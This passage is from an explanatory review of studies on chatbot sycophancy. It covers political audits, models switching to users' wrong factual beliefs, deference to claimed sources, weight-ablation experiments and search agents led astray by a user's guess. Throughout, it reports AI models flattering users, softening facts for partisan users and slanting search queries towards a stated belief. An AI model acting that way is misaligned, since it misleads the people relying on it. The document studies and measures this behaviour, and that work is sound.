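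Refusals also make it harder to measure how far the answers follow the user. Claude's estimate for abortion is based on 65 answers, which mostly went to one kind of user. Timoneda therefore recalculated each system's result, scoring every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken that result. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's answers still followed the user under this strict test.

All six systems moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion isn't because they can't adapt. But all six condemned Nazism even to a sympathiser, and four held almost the same position on climate change for every user. Gemma gave climate sceptics a position only about half the time. Grok 4.3 answered them but was less firm. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it averaged 6.8 for strong sceptics and 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing.

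An average can also hide a change between versions. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.1 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.7. But when Grok 3 took a position, it moved towards users on both sides, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives.

### Four statements of opinion

Timoneda also scored the replies that users received while they were still explaining their views on abortion. The users were of five types, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. For DeepSeek, each step towards the liberal end raised the reply's score by 0.35 points after the user's first statement and by 1.08 after the fourth (0.31 and 1.02 for Mistral). After the fourth statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

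Both systems later refused about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but by then their replies had already leaned towards the user.

The other systems didn't show such steady growth. Claude stayed at the midpoint for three statements and then moved towards strong conservatives, though each of those replies also argued for exceptions such as ectopic pregnancy. Grok argued against strong liberals. Timoneda hadn't planned this analysis, and it covers only one topic.

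The query also varies in this comparison. Liberal and conservative users type different statements, so part of the difference may come from the model replying to what each one wrote. The statements escalate, so the growth could come from the fourth being stronger than the first rather than from the model having read four of them. Researchers could separate these two explanations by putting the four statements in random order or repeating a mild one four times.

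### Users who argue but never name their politics

Few people announce that they are conservative Republicans before asking a question. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. Each simulated user had one of five political outlooks, from extreme left to extreme right, and one of three tones. The researchers ran each combination 100 times with ChatGPT-4o and with Grok, ending every conversation with the same questions.

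One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" more than 85 per cent of the time to centrist and liberal users, but about 60 to 70 per cent of the time to extreme conservatives. Grok did so about 75 per cent of the time for liberals and 65 per cent for extreme conservatives. The less categorical replies typically acknowledged "concerns" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence, so the conclusion was usually the same but sounded less firm.

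The effect didn't appear on every factual question. Both chatbots nearly always rejected the idea that vaccines do more harm than good, and ChatGPT's answer about the main cause of global warming didn't vary with the user's politics.

Recommendations varied much more. The two conservative personas received 95 per cent of Grok's recommendations of news outlets that the ratings company AllSides places on the right, and the two liberal personas received 81 per cent of its recommendations of outlets on the left. ChatGPT suggested health-food restaurants disproportionately to the extreme liberal, which looks more like a stereotype than agreement with anything the user had said.

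The abstract of *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged towards users' views in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. This is weaker evidence, because one measure of agreement relied on the simulated user to judge when it had won the argument. However, the researchers found that most simulated users held their own position.

The final questions were identical, but the conversations before them differed in the chatbot's own replies as well as the user's opinions. If ChatGPT had already conceded that some worries about elections were reasonable, its later hedging may have come from staying consistent with that reply. Bisbee and colleagues also regard their results as an upper limit on what ordinary users would see, since their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

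### The same test in real conversations

Bisbee and colleagues also looked for a similar effect outside an experiment, in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compiled 60 pairs of politically coded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and used them to score the user's and the chatbot's language from −1 (all liberal terms) to 1 (all conservative terms). They excluded requests for a particular political perspective, such as a persuasive essay. In the 7,674 conversations they analysed, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. Controlling for topic, country and ChatGPT version made almost no difference to this association.

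WildChat has a serious selection problem. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT through their own website and recorded people who agreed to it. These people may have been unusually interested in the technology or in testing its limits, and they may have typed differently because they knew they were being recorded. In several hundred thousand conversations, the researchers found only 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. The collection therefore can't show how ChatGPT treats typical conservatives.

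Bisbee and colleagues consider 0.32 a cautious estimate, because brief conversations give a chatbot little information about a user. But the figure could also overstate accommodation, since the users wrote their own questions. Someone who asks about voter fraud will naturally get a reply containing the words "voter fraud". The liberal counterpart on the researchers' list, "voter suppression", means something different, so a reply that used it would answer a different question. A chatbot that just answered each question as asked could therefore produce much of the correlation.

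When the researchers compared different conversations by the same person, the figure rose to 0.42. Many of these users switched between liberal and conservative language from one conversation to the next, and ChatGPT's language tended to switch with them. This suggests that ChatGPT was responding more to the user's words in the current conversation than to a fixed profile of the user.

### Wrong beliefs about facts

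Questions about political opinions rarely have a correct answer to judge a change against. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, avoided this problem by using 12,165 factual yes-or-no questions from real Chinese searches. They tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, each with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Each prompt contained either the question alone or the question followed by "I think the answer is Yes. What do you think?" or the same words with "No". The models could answer only yes, no or uncertain.

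Each stated belief was right for some questions and wrong for others. The last column of the table adds an instruction not to accommodate the user's view unless the facts support it.

| Share of answers that were wrong | No belief stated | User is right | User is wrong | User is wrong, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.6% | 21.2% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 29.3% | 25.7% | 41.4% | 33.5% |
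| DeepSeek | 21.0% | 22.6% | 22.1% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 19.9% | 18.5% | 26.9% | 22.8% |
| Doubao | 12.5% | 15.5% | 21.6% | 12.3% |
| Doubao, reasoning | 21.1% | 21.8% | 31.1% | 31.5% |

In five of the six rows, the models gave more wrong answers when the user's stated belief was wrong than when it was right. This comparison isolates the effect of the belief better than a comparison with prompts that state no belief, because only the prompts that state one add "What do you think?"

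DeepSeek without reasoning is the exception. It seems to have drifted towards "no" whatever the user thought, and auditors need cues in both directions to tell such a drift from sycophancy. When users wrongly said "no", its accuracy fell by 9.2 points compared with no stated belief, but when they wrongly said "yes", it rose by 7.1 points. Its overall share of wrong answers was almost the same whether the user was right or wrong. Without these comparisons, it would have looked severely sycophantic, because when the user was wrong, 12.1 per cent of its previously correct answers became wrong and 18.4 per cent became uncertain, the highest rates in the study.

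Some of the movement between categories must also be chance. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test ten times on 100 of the questions, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers becoming wrong averaged 6.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.6. A useful benchmark would be how often an answer changes when the model gets the same prompt twice.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed some of the harm. Doubao with reasoning was right about 63 per cent of the time with or without a wrong belief from the user. But with the wrong belief, its wrong answers rose by 10 points because its uncertain answers fell from 16 per cent to 6 per cent. Reasoning made all three models more likely to go from uncertain to wrong. With reasoning on, a wrong belief turned 56 per cent of Qwen's uncertain answers into wrong ones.

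The instruction against accommodating the user had mixed results. It worked best for Qwen with reasoning, which gave correct answers to mistaken users 63.3 per cent of the time with the instruction and 56.1 per cent without it. DeepSeek without reasoning gave fewer wrong answers, but it gave more uncertain answers rather than more correct ones. Doubao without reasoning gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones, and half its answers were uncertain.

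With the instruction, even users who were right got fewer correct answers. Doubao's rate for these users fell from 52.7 to 42.5 per cent when it answered without reasoning. The prompt may have encouraged this, because the warning came with a direction to answer "uncertain" if the model lacked confidence.

### Cues from memory and earlier conversations

A cue that a user gives in one conversation can also change the chatbot's answers in another. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT typically Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They entered these through either its memory or custom instructions, a settings page where users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions in new conversations and compared the answers with those from an account with no such information.

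When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT with Republican custom instructions recommended supporting families and communities, for instance through church programmes, and securing borders. It recommended education and action on climate change when the instructions were Democratic. None of the opinions in the instructions mentioned churches, borders or the climate, so the model apparently inferred a wider political outlook from them.

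The study mostly used one answer per question, so it can't show how much of this would have happened by chance. The researchers also measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of distinct words they shared by the number of distinct words found in either. On average, the two Republican versions, one from memory and one from custom instructions, scored 0.23, while the Republican and Democratic versions from memory scored 0.24. Word overlap therefore shows no political pattern in these comparisons, and the evidence comes from the content of individual answers.

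Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for their everyday questions. The researchers then gave several models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" All ten came from Reddit, where other users had judged the person who posted each one to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

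Without any history, this happened in 30 per cent of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 73 per cent from GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a student's conversations raised Gemini's rate by 12 percentage points, but adding unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length raised it by 9, so most of the increase may have had nothing to do with the student. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 25 points with a student's conversations and 15 with synthetic ones, though the researchers had to exclude many of its runs because long histories made it produce nonsense.

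Short profiles summarising each student had larger effects, of 45 points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profiles or the full conversations. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. Giving the models a stranger's profile with the same instruction would help separate the two effects.

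For political explanations, the students rated how closely each reply matched their own views. Giving the model a student's history made no significant difference on average. It brought replies closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

MIT researchers who studied 16 million chatbot answers about an election also concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering" (Fortune, 2025). Cen, a member of the team, suggested that a chatbot start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there.

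### From a cue effect to everyday use

Auditors choose how often to supply a cue, so their results don't show how often real users supply one. Few opening prompts in the German survey for Medienanstalt NRW stated an opinion. If 3 per cent of conservatives' conversations contained a cue as strong as Törnberg and Schimmel's preamble, a shift of 28 to 62 points in those conversations would change the average for all conservatives' conversations by only about 1 to 2 points.

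Memory could make cues much more common. After two weeks of ordinary use, 71 per cent of the students in Jain and colleagues' study thought GPT-4.1 Mini's guess about their politics was at least somewhat accurate, and 45 per cent thought the same of Claude's. If a chatbot keeps what it has inferred, every question could come with a cue, even if the user never types another opinion. Cues may not have to be opinions, since personal details changed which issues and parties chatbots emphasised in Geiß's study of the Norwegian election.

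The cue effect may also depend on the question, as in the invented coffee example, and these audits mostly held fairly neutral questions fixed.

The audits also do not measure what people believe after reading the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a reply can favour the user's leaning without pushing her decision further that way.

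## Experiments on what in the prompt the model follows

When a user tells a chatbot "I'm sure coffee is good for me", she shows what she would like to hear, but she also adds a claim about coffee to the prompt. Language models change their answers in response to all kinds of text, such as a pasted article or a search result, and users usually want them to. Shapira and colleagues use the term in-context updating for when a model revises its answer in light of information it receives during the conversation. If a model would change its answer just as much when the same claim came from a stranger, the change may have little to do with pleasing the user.

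### The same claim from someone else

Shapira and colleagues tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took difficult multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and counted how often the model switched to it. To make the wrong option tempting, they used the one that another model picked as the most plausible.

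In these experiments, the question and the wrong answer stayed the same and only the person or source endorsing it changed. In some prompts the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others the user reported the view of a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. The models followed false claims from all of them. They followed credible sources far more often than the user's own opinion, and the user's opinion more often than that of a friend or stranger without credentials.

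Under Atwell and colleagues' test, a model is sycophantic to the extent that the user influences it more than a stranger does. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar result from 2025, in which first-person claims swayed models more than third-person ones, whatever expertise the user professed.

A user who writes "my friend thinks it's C" may be hinting that she thinks so too, so a model that follows the friend could still be responding to the user. Shapira and colleagues separated the two influences in a further test, in which a professor backed one wrong answer and the user openly backed another. When the models changed their answers, they usually switched to the professor's, often by a large margin.

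The researchers also described a source as right 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and the models followed it more often as the figure rose. An answer from a lookup tool was especially influential, but most models changed their answers nearly as much when the user merely said the tool had returned it. A coffee drinker who says her doctor recommends coffee may therefore get a more agreeable reply than one who gives only her own opinion, even though the model can't check what the doctor said.

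### Hiding the answer from the user

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models flatter users less when the user won't see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false belief increased wrong answers by about the same amount whether or not the user would see the reply. The models had understood the instructions, since they could use this information in a separate points game where the best choice depended on whether the user would see the reply. The result is evidence against the idea that a model works out, reply by reply, what will win the user's approval.

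### Less sycophantic or more stubborn?

Shapira and colleagues then compared how often each model adopted an answer when the user suggested it and when a credible source did. This time, the model had initially got half the questions wrong, and for these the suggested answer was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
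| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many good corrections. Even if every answer it adopted from a credible source was correct, it accepted only 27 of every 50 correct suggestions. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of suggested answers, so it must have accepted at least 28 of every 50 wrong answers that users suggested.

Sonnet 5's odds of adopting an answer were about 14 times as high when the answer came from a credible source as when it came from the user. For Opus 5, they were 1.4 times as high. A sycophancy score based only on the user column would not show this difference.

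The same trade-off appeared when the researchers changed the instructions to a single model, so it may not just reflect differences in how firmly each model holds its first answer. They told the model to defer less to the user and didn't mention other sources, yet it also became less willing to follow credible sources. Among the four large models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

### Removing a thousand weights

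To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery, Shapira and colleagues altered two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each of these models has billions. The researchers collected 512 examples in which a model had given way to a user's unsupported claim or doubt. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would suppress those replies:

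score = −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*, averaged over the examples.

Here *ℓ* is the loss, which is higher when the model gives the reply a lower probability. A large positive score means removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero.

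On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 37.5 per cent of the time, down from 57.4 per cent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made no difference. Llama's scores on tests of reading, knowledge and coding stayed close to those of the original model.

But the altered models also responded less to reliable sources, although none of the 512 examples included one. When a source gave Llama the right answer to a question it had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before the removal and by 2.86 after it. When the user gave the right answer, they rose by 5.91 before and 2.95 after. Llama therefore lost about half of its response to both sources and users. Qwen lost about a quarter of its response to sources and 30 per cent of its response to users.

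The researchers also selected weights using only examples with reliable sources. This set shared 39 per cent of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen. Two sycophancy sets chosen from different examples shared about 85 and 70 per cent. A set chosen for recalling facts shared about 1 per cent with the sycophancy set.

An overlap of a third is far too large to be chance, but part of the behaviour may still be specific to the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), which also keeps the suggested answer fixed and changes only its attribution, argues in its subtitle that "Source Deference and User Agreement Are Not Interchangeable". Two small models are not enough to tell how far the large commercial ones share weights between the two behaviours.

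### What training on approval can still explain

Earlier research found that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. The audience test is fairly easy to reconcile with the view that sycophancy comes from training on such ratings. Training could leave a model with a habit of giving users' claims too much weight, and that habit need not depend on who is watching, just as people brought up to say "please" often say it to voice assistants.

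Some of Shapira and colleagues' own results support this reply. They tried statements of desire, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Before they removed any weights, Qwen followed these statements 74 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for statements of belief or doubt. For Llama, both figures were about 57 per cent. A user's hopes aren't evidence about a science question, so weighing evidence can't explain why the models followed them.

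A chatbot might confirm an answer to please the user, or it might simply favor any option that the prompt mentions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that could distinguish between these explanations. In one, a professor hopes that a certain answer is right, and in another, a sentence only notes that the answer is among the options.

Removing the weights also had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on excessive agreement with users' personal and moral views. Llama's average score for positive feedback on users' work was 49.4 before the removal and 49.9 after. In-context updating may therefore explain much of the agreement with users on facts but little of the flattering feedback.

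Training checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, provide more direct evidence. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked checkpoints of several open models to approve everyday choices, such as a name for a cat. Telling OLMo 3.1 32B "I've settled on" an option raised agreement by 19 points before the stage that trains on preferred and rejected replies, and by 42 points after it.

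This shows that preference training can increase agreement with users, but it might also increase deference to professors and textbooks. Testing agreement with users and deference to these other sources at every checkpoint would show whether training changes the weight of users' claims in particular. The two explanations are compatible, because training on approval may determine how much weight the model gives a user's claim while the model processes that claim much like any other.

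### Naming an answer and objecting to one

A user who says "No, it's Paris" both objects to the model's answer and supplies another. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the objection from the alternative by varying the user's second message after a short-answer question. The table covers 200 trivia questions, of which Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
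|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer the user names, not the user's stance, and this describes the corrections well. Naming the right answer without objecting fixed 57 errors, while objecting alone fixed 12. In almost every combination of model and dataset tested, a correct answer from the user fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

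It summarizes the losses poorly, because an objection alone made the model abandon 71 right answers, nearly as many as naming a wrong answer did. Objecting clearly has an effect, but it doesn't tell the model which answer to switch to. Strangely, objecting and naming a wrong answer together led to fewer losses than either did alone. This negative interaction is large, though differences in wording may explain part of it.

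The models took answers from documents too. Tran found that inserting a sentence from a reference text corrected between 67 and 76 per cent of persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12 per cent when it didn't. This fits the idea that models pick up claims from their context whoever makes them. But the models were small, and they often just copied the phrase they had been given, which they couldn't do for a question about coffee and health because no single phrase answers it.

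### "Right?" and "maybe?"

In a study of 106 models, Parikh found that hesitant users moved the models' answers more than confident users did, the opposite of what we would expect if models simply weighed claims as evidence. The models answered yes or no to questions about 20 everyday decisions, including which job offer to take. Each question came in several versions, and the study covered both options of every decision, so a model's own preferences cancelled out.

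| Neutral question | Yes to the neutral question | Yes to "..., right?" | Yes to "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Part of the difference probably comes from what the sentences mean. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could be read as a question about only whether Luna might be better, which is easy to agree with for either name. That reading is less natural for "I should go with Luna, maybe?", but this wording still got 21 points more agreement than the version with "right?".

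Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models, so the models didn't consistently resist users who revealed a preference. Pleasing the user doesn't explain the pattern either, since "right?" asks for a yes. One recent GPT model agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when she said she had settled on the name.

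Parikh concludes that models respond to how a request is phrased. With the first wording in the table, newer models tended to agree less than older ones when the user asked "right?" If developers had trained the newer models against that phrasing, an audit that used only such requests would make the problem look solved, even though these models still agree readily with a user who states her choice outright.

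The agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because the owner's liking for a cat's name is about the best reason to choose it. The study also counted only yes answers, so a lower figure could mean more disagreement or more refusals to choose.

The table also shows that the measured effect of adding "right?" depends on the baseline. For the same models, it lowered agreement by 17 points when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and by about 1 point when the neutral question named both options. An auditor who had tried only one neutral wording would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one it was.

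### Asking for support

A user can also tell the model which side to take. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) compared such instructions with a belief stated on its own in *Confirming Our Biases?*. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity, and ran each ten times on six models. Every prompt stated a belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half the prompts also asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the user's view.

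The prompts were balanced, so a model that ignored both the belief and the instruction would match each half the time. Answers followed the instruction 63 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the topic, but matched a belief stated without an instruction only 43 to 57 per cent of the time.

Some of these matches would have happened anyway. Suppose the prompt determines the answer in a share *s* of cases and makes no difference in the rest, where half the answers match by chance. The match rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so *s* = 2 × (match rate) − 1. By this simple estimate, the instruction determined roughly 25 to 69 per cent of the answers, and the belief alone determined at most 13 per cent. On the French Revolution, the answers matched the user's view less than half the time.

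The instruction also affected answers to factual questions. When the question was whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, 75 per cent of answers followed the instruction. Some models' "no" answers cited curved surfaces, where the angles have a different sum.

An instruction to give supporting reasons is close to a directional query, and following it is close to literal answering. In this experiment, literal answering therefore had a much larger effect than accommodation. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the request to support "my own view" came with a stated belief. The questions also concerned extreme claims, such as that abortion is "totally justified". A model could move well towards the user's view and still answer no, which may be why the effect of belief is so much smaller here than in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit.

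### Any earlier message can change the answer

A message that states a belief also turns a single prompt into a conversation, and that change alone can affect the reply. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) measured this effect separately in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They gave eight older models, including GPT-4o, decision problems that tend to bring out nine human biases. Each model received each problem on its own, after a neutral message from the user, and after a biased one.

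For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias was 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. The biased message produced less bias than the neutral one, and having any earlier message accounted for the whole increase. Without the neutral condition, the increase would have seemed to come from the user's bias. A neutral message increased bias in seven of the eight models.

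The study provides little evidence about confirmation bias itself, which hardly changed with either kind of message. It also measured bias in the models' own decisions rather than agreement with the user. But any audit that puts a belief in an earlier message should include the same control. Jain and colleagues used unrelated conversations as the control, and these accounted for most of the increase in Gemini's agreement.

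### Dividing the cue effect

These experiments suggest a finer division of the cue effect. In the invented coffee example, "I'm sure coffee is good for me" raised the score of the answer to a neutral question from 50 to 58. Suppose the auditor had also tried an irrelevant sentence and a stranger's opinion, with these invented results:

| Added to the neutral question | Score | Increase over the row above |
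|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | |
| "I'm writing this in my kitchen." | 51 | 1 |
| "Someone I met is sure coffee is good for people." | 55 | 4 |
| "I'm sure coffee is good for me." | 58 | 3 |

Of the 8 points, 1 comes from the extra text, 4 from the claim about coffee, and 3 from the fact that the user makes the claim. An ordinary audit would report all 8 as accommodation, which is correct under the definition used here because the user's cue changed the answer. But the 4 points from the claim itself come from general updating on context, and only the 3 points from the user making it might need an explanation based on pleasing the user.

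General updating can still produce confirming answers. People mostly write down claims they believe and paste in articles they chose to read, so a model that gave every claim a fair weight would tend to move towards their views. If the coffee drinker pastes in five favourable studies and leaves out the unfavourable ones, the model is in the same position as Batista and Griffiths' ideal reasoner. The slant then comes from her selective exposure before she asked anything.

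### When the model writes the search

In all these experiments, the user's words went straight to the model that answered. Many chatbots can now search for information, and the model writes the search queries. Xiao and Yu (2026) studied how a user's guess affects each step of such a search in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*.

The experiments used small collections of invented documents about fictional people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. A typical question was who had written a set of tables. Three documents, including the records from the time, supported the right author, and three supported a wrong one. The model could take up to eight actions, each either a keyword search or opening a document. In some runs, the user named the wrong author, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

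The table gives the falls, in percentage points, that followed the wrong guess. "Opposing evidence" means documents that supported the right author.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches that found opposing evidence | Runs in which the model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
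| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The six models that did worse failed at different steps. The two GPT models mostly stopped finding the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually found them but opened them less often. The other three usually opened them and still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu excluded a tenth model because too many of its responses were missing.

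Sonnet 5's result is surprising because it adopted users' suggestions 78 per cent of the time in the multiple-choice test. In that test it had only the user's suggestion and its own knowledge to go on, whereas in this task it had documents to read and the user had asked for a check. A model that readily updates on its context may do well when the context includes good evidence, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

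The search queries show where the GPT models went wrong. Luna included the wrong author's name in 14 per cent of its queries when the user made no guess, and in 79 per cent after the user suggested that author. Searching for a suggested name is a sensible way to check it, and another example of the positive test strategy. But the search tool matched keywords and returned only three documents at a time, so these queries mostly brought back documents that supported the guess. Xiao and Yu couldn't tell whether the model was looking for confirmation or just repeating the user's words.

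*Failing to Falsify* points out that research on confirmation bias in language models has mostly examined how they judge a claim they are given. Such tests would miss a model that never finds the opposing evidence.

Following the user's lead also helped when the guess was right, raising Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points. Because wrong guesses lowered it by 43.5 points, users would have to guess right more than about 59 per cent of the time for their guesses to help Luna on average.

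Search can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the user gives no opinion. In a separate experiment without a user's guess, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first results. Putting a document supporting the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models choose that answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. The order had little effect when the models received all the evidence in the prompt.

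### Whose query is it?

Robertson and colleagues counted the text of a Google search as the user's contribution, which made sense when people typed their own searches. A search agent writes queries itself, so a log could include one-sided searches that the user never wrote. If the coffee drinker says "I'm sure coffee is good for me. What are the health effects of coffee?", the model might search for "coffee health benefits" and get the narrow results that Leung and Urminsky describe. The model would have made the query one-sided in response to her stated belief, even though her question was neutral.

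The model's query, *q′*, depends on both the user's query *q* and the cue *c*. An audit that keeps *q* fixed will count any effect of *c* on *q′* as accommodation. Someone who sees only the search engine's records will attribute the same effect to the user's wording. Researchers therefore need to record the user's message and the model's searches separately. The model's rewriting can also reduce a slant, as Bing's sometimes did in Leung and Urminsky's study.

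Xiao and Yu tried to correct the searches with two instructions. One was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. They tested both on six models after the user had guessed wrong.

| Change in correct answers (percentage points) | Search for evidence against | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
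| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the GPT models to look for opposing evidence recovered most of the accuracy they had lost, as expected if their main problem was failing to find that evidence. An instruction to read both sides is less useful when a model has seen evidence for only one. GLM-5 improved by 30 points although it opened opposing documents hardly more often than before, so the instruction must have changed something else, perhaps how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened opposing documents more often but gave fewer correct answers.

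## How user and model influence each other over a conversation

Something the user said can slant the search queries a model writes. Over a conversation, the model's replies can also slant the user's questions, because she reads each reply before typing her next message. A study that treats these questions as unaffected by the model will count part of the model's influence as the user's.

### A slant that comes back

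Suppose the coffee drinker's first question leans towards her belief by 10 points. The chatbot answers literally and adds 8 points because she has said that coffee is good for her. The answer leans by 18 points, 10 from her wording and 8 from accommodation. Suppose also that each later question leans by her usual 10 points plus half the slant of the answer she has just read. If *qₜ* is the lean of question *t* and *aₜ* the lean of its answer, then after the first exchange

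*qₜ* = 10 + 0.5*aₜ₋₁* and *aₜ* = *qₜ* + 8.

| Exchange | Lean of her question | Added by accommodation | Lean of the answer | Apparent share of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| 2 | 19 | 8 | 27 | 70% |
| 3 | 23.5 | 8 | 31.5 | 75% |
| Long run | 28 | 8 | 36 | 78% |

An auditor who tested a late exchange with the question held fixed would attribute 8 points of the answer's 36-point slant to accommodation and the other 28 to the user's wording. But if the chatbot had never accommodated her, its answers would have settled at 20 points. Accommodation was therefore responsible for 16 points, twice the auditor's estimate, because half of each answer's slant carried over into her next question.

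These numbers are invented, and the 0.5 matters most. If people's questions don't depend on the answers they have read, we can see the whole effect in a single exchange.

### Chatbots that take sides

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned 148 new people a chatbot biased either towards or against the view each person had just stated. The three political topics and the essay task were the same as in their comparison of chatbots with a search engine. The chatbots retrieved only neutral documents and documents from one side, and had instructions to favour that side. In pilot tests, a more strongly biased version gave opinions instead of answering questions and people lost interest, so the researchers reduced the bias.

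| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of belief-consistent queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Excess of belief-consistent sentences in the essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with a new article on their own side (five-point scale) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

People with a neutral chatbot showed an excess of only 16 points, so about 27 of the 43 points, or nearly two thirds, came from the system's bias. The rule that Robertson and colleagues applied to Google, which counts the text of a query as the user's contribution, would attribute all 43 points to the users, because everyone wrote their own queries.

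That estimate is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the neutral group. It consisted of the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment, and people recruited later may have differed in other ways. The agreeing and opposing groups were randomised, and the 31-point gap between them shows that the system affected what people asked, but the split into 27 and 16 is less certain. The query count is also odd. Sharma and colleagues report coding an additional 265 queries, but 148 people who each had to enter at least three must have entered at least 444.

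The influence on later queries was probably larger than 27 points, because that figure includes first queries, which people typed before reading any reply. People with the agreeing chatbot entered 3.65 queries on average. If their first queries had an excess of 16 per cent, like the neutral group's average, their later ones must have averaged about 53 per cent to bring the overall average to 43 per cent.

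This may have happened even if the agreeing chatbot didn't make people want confirmation more. A chatbot that keeps bringing up one side's arguments gives the user more of them to ask about, and the coders would count each such follow-up as belief-consistent. One participant began a query with "Yeah, give me that information please" and went on to ask for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

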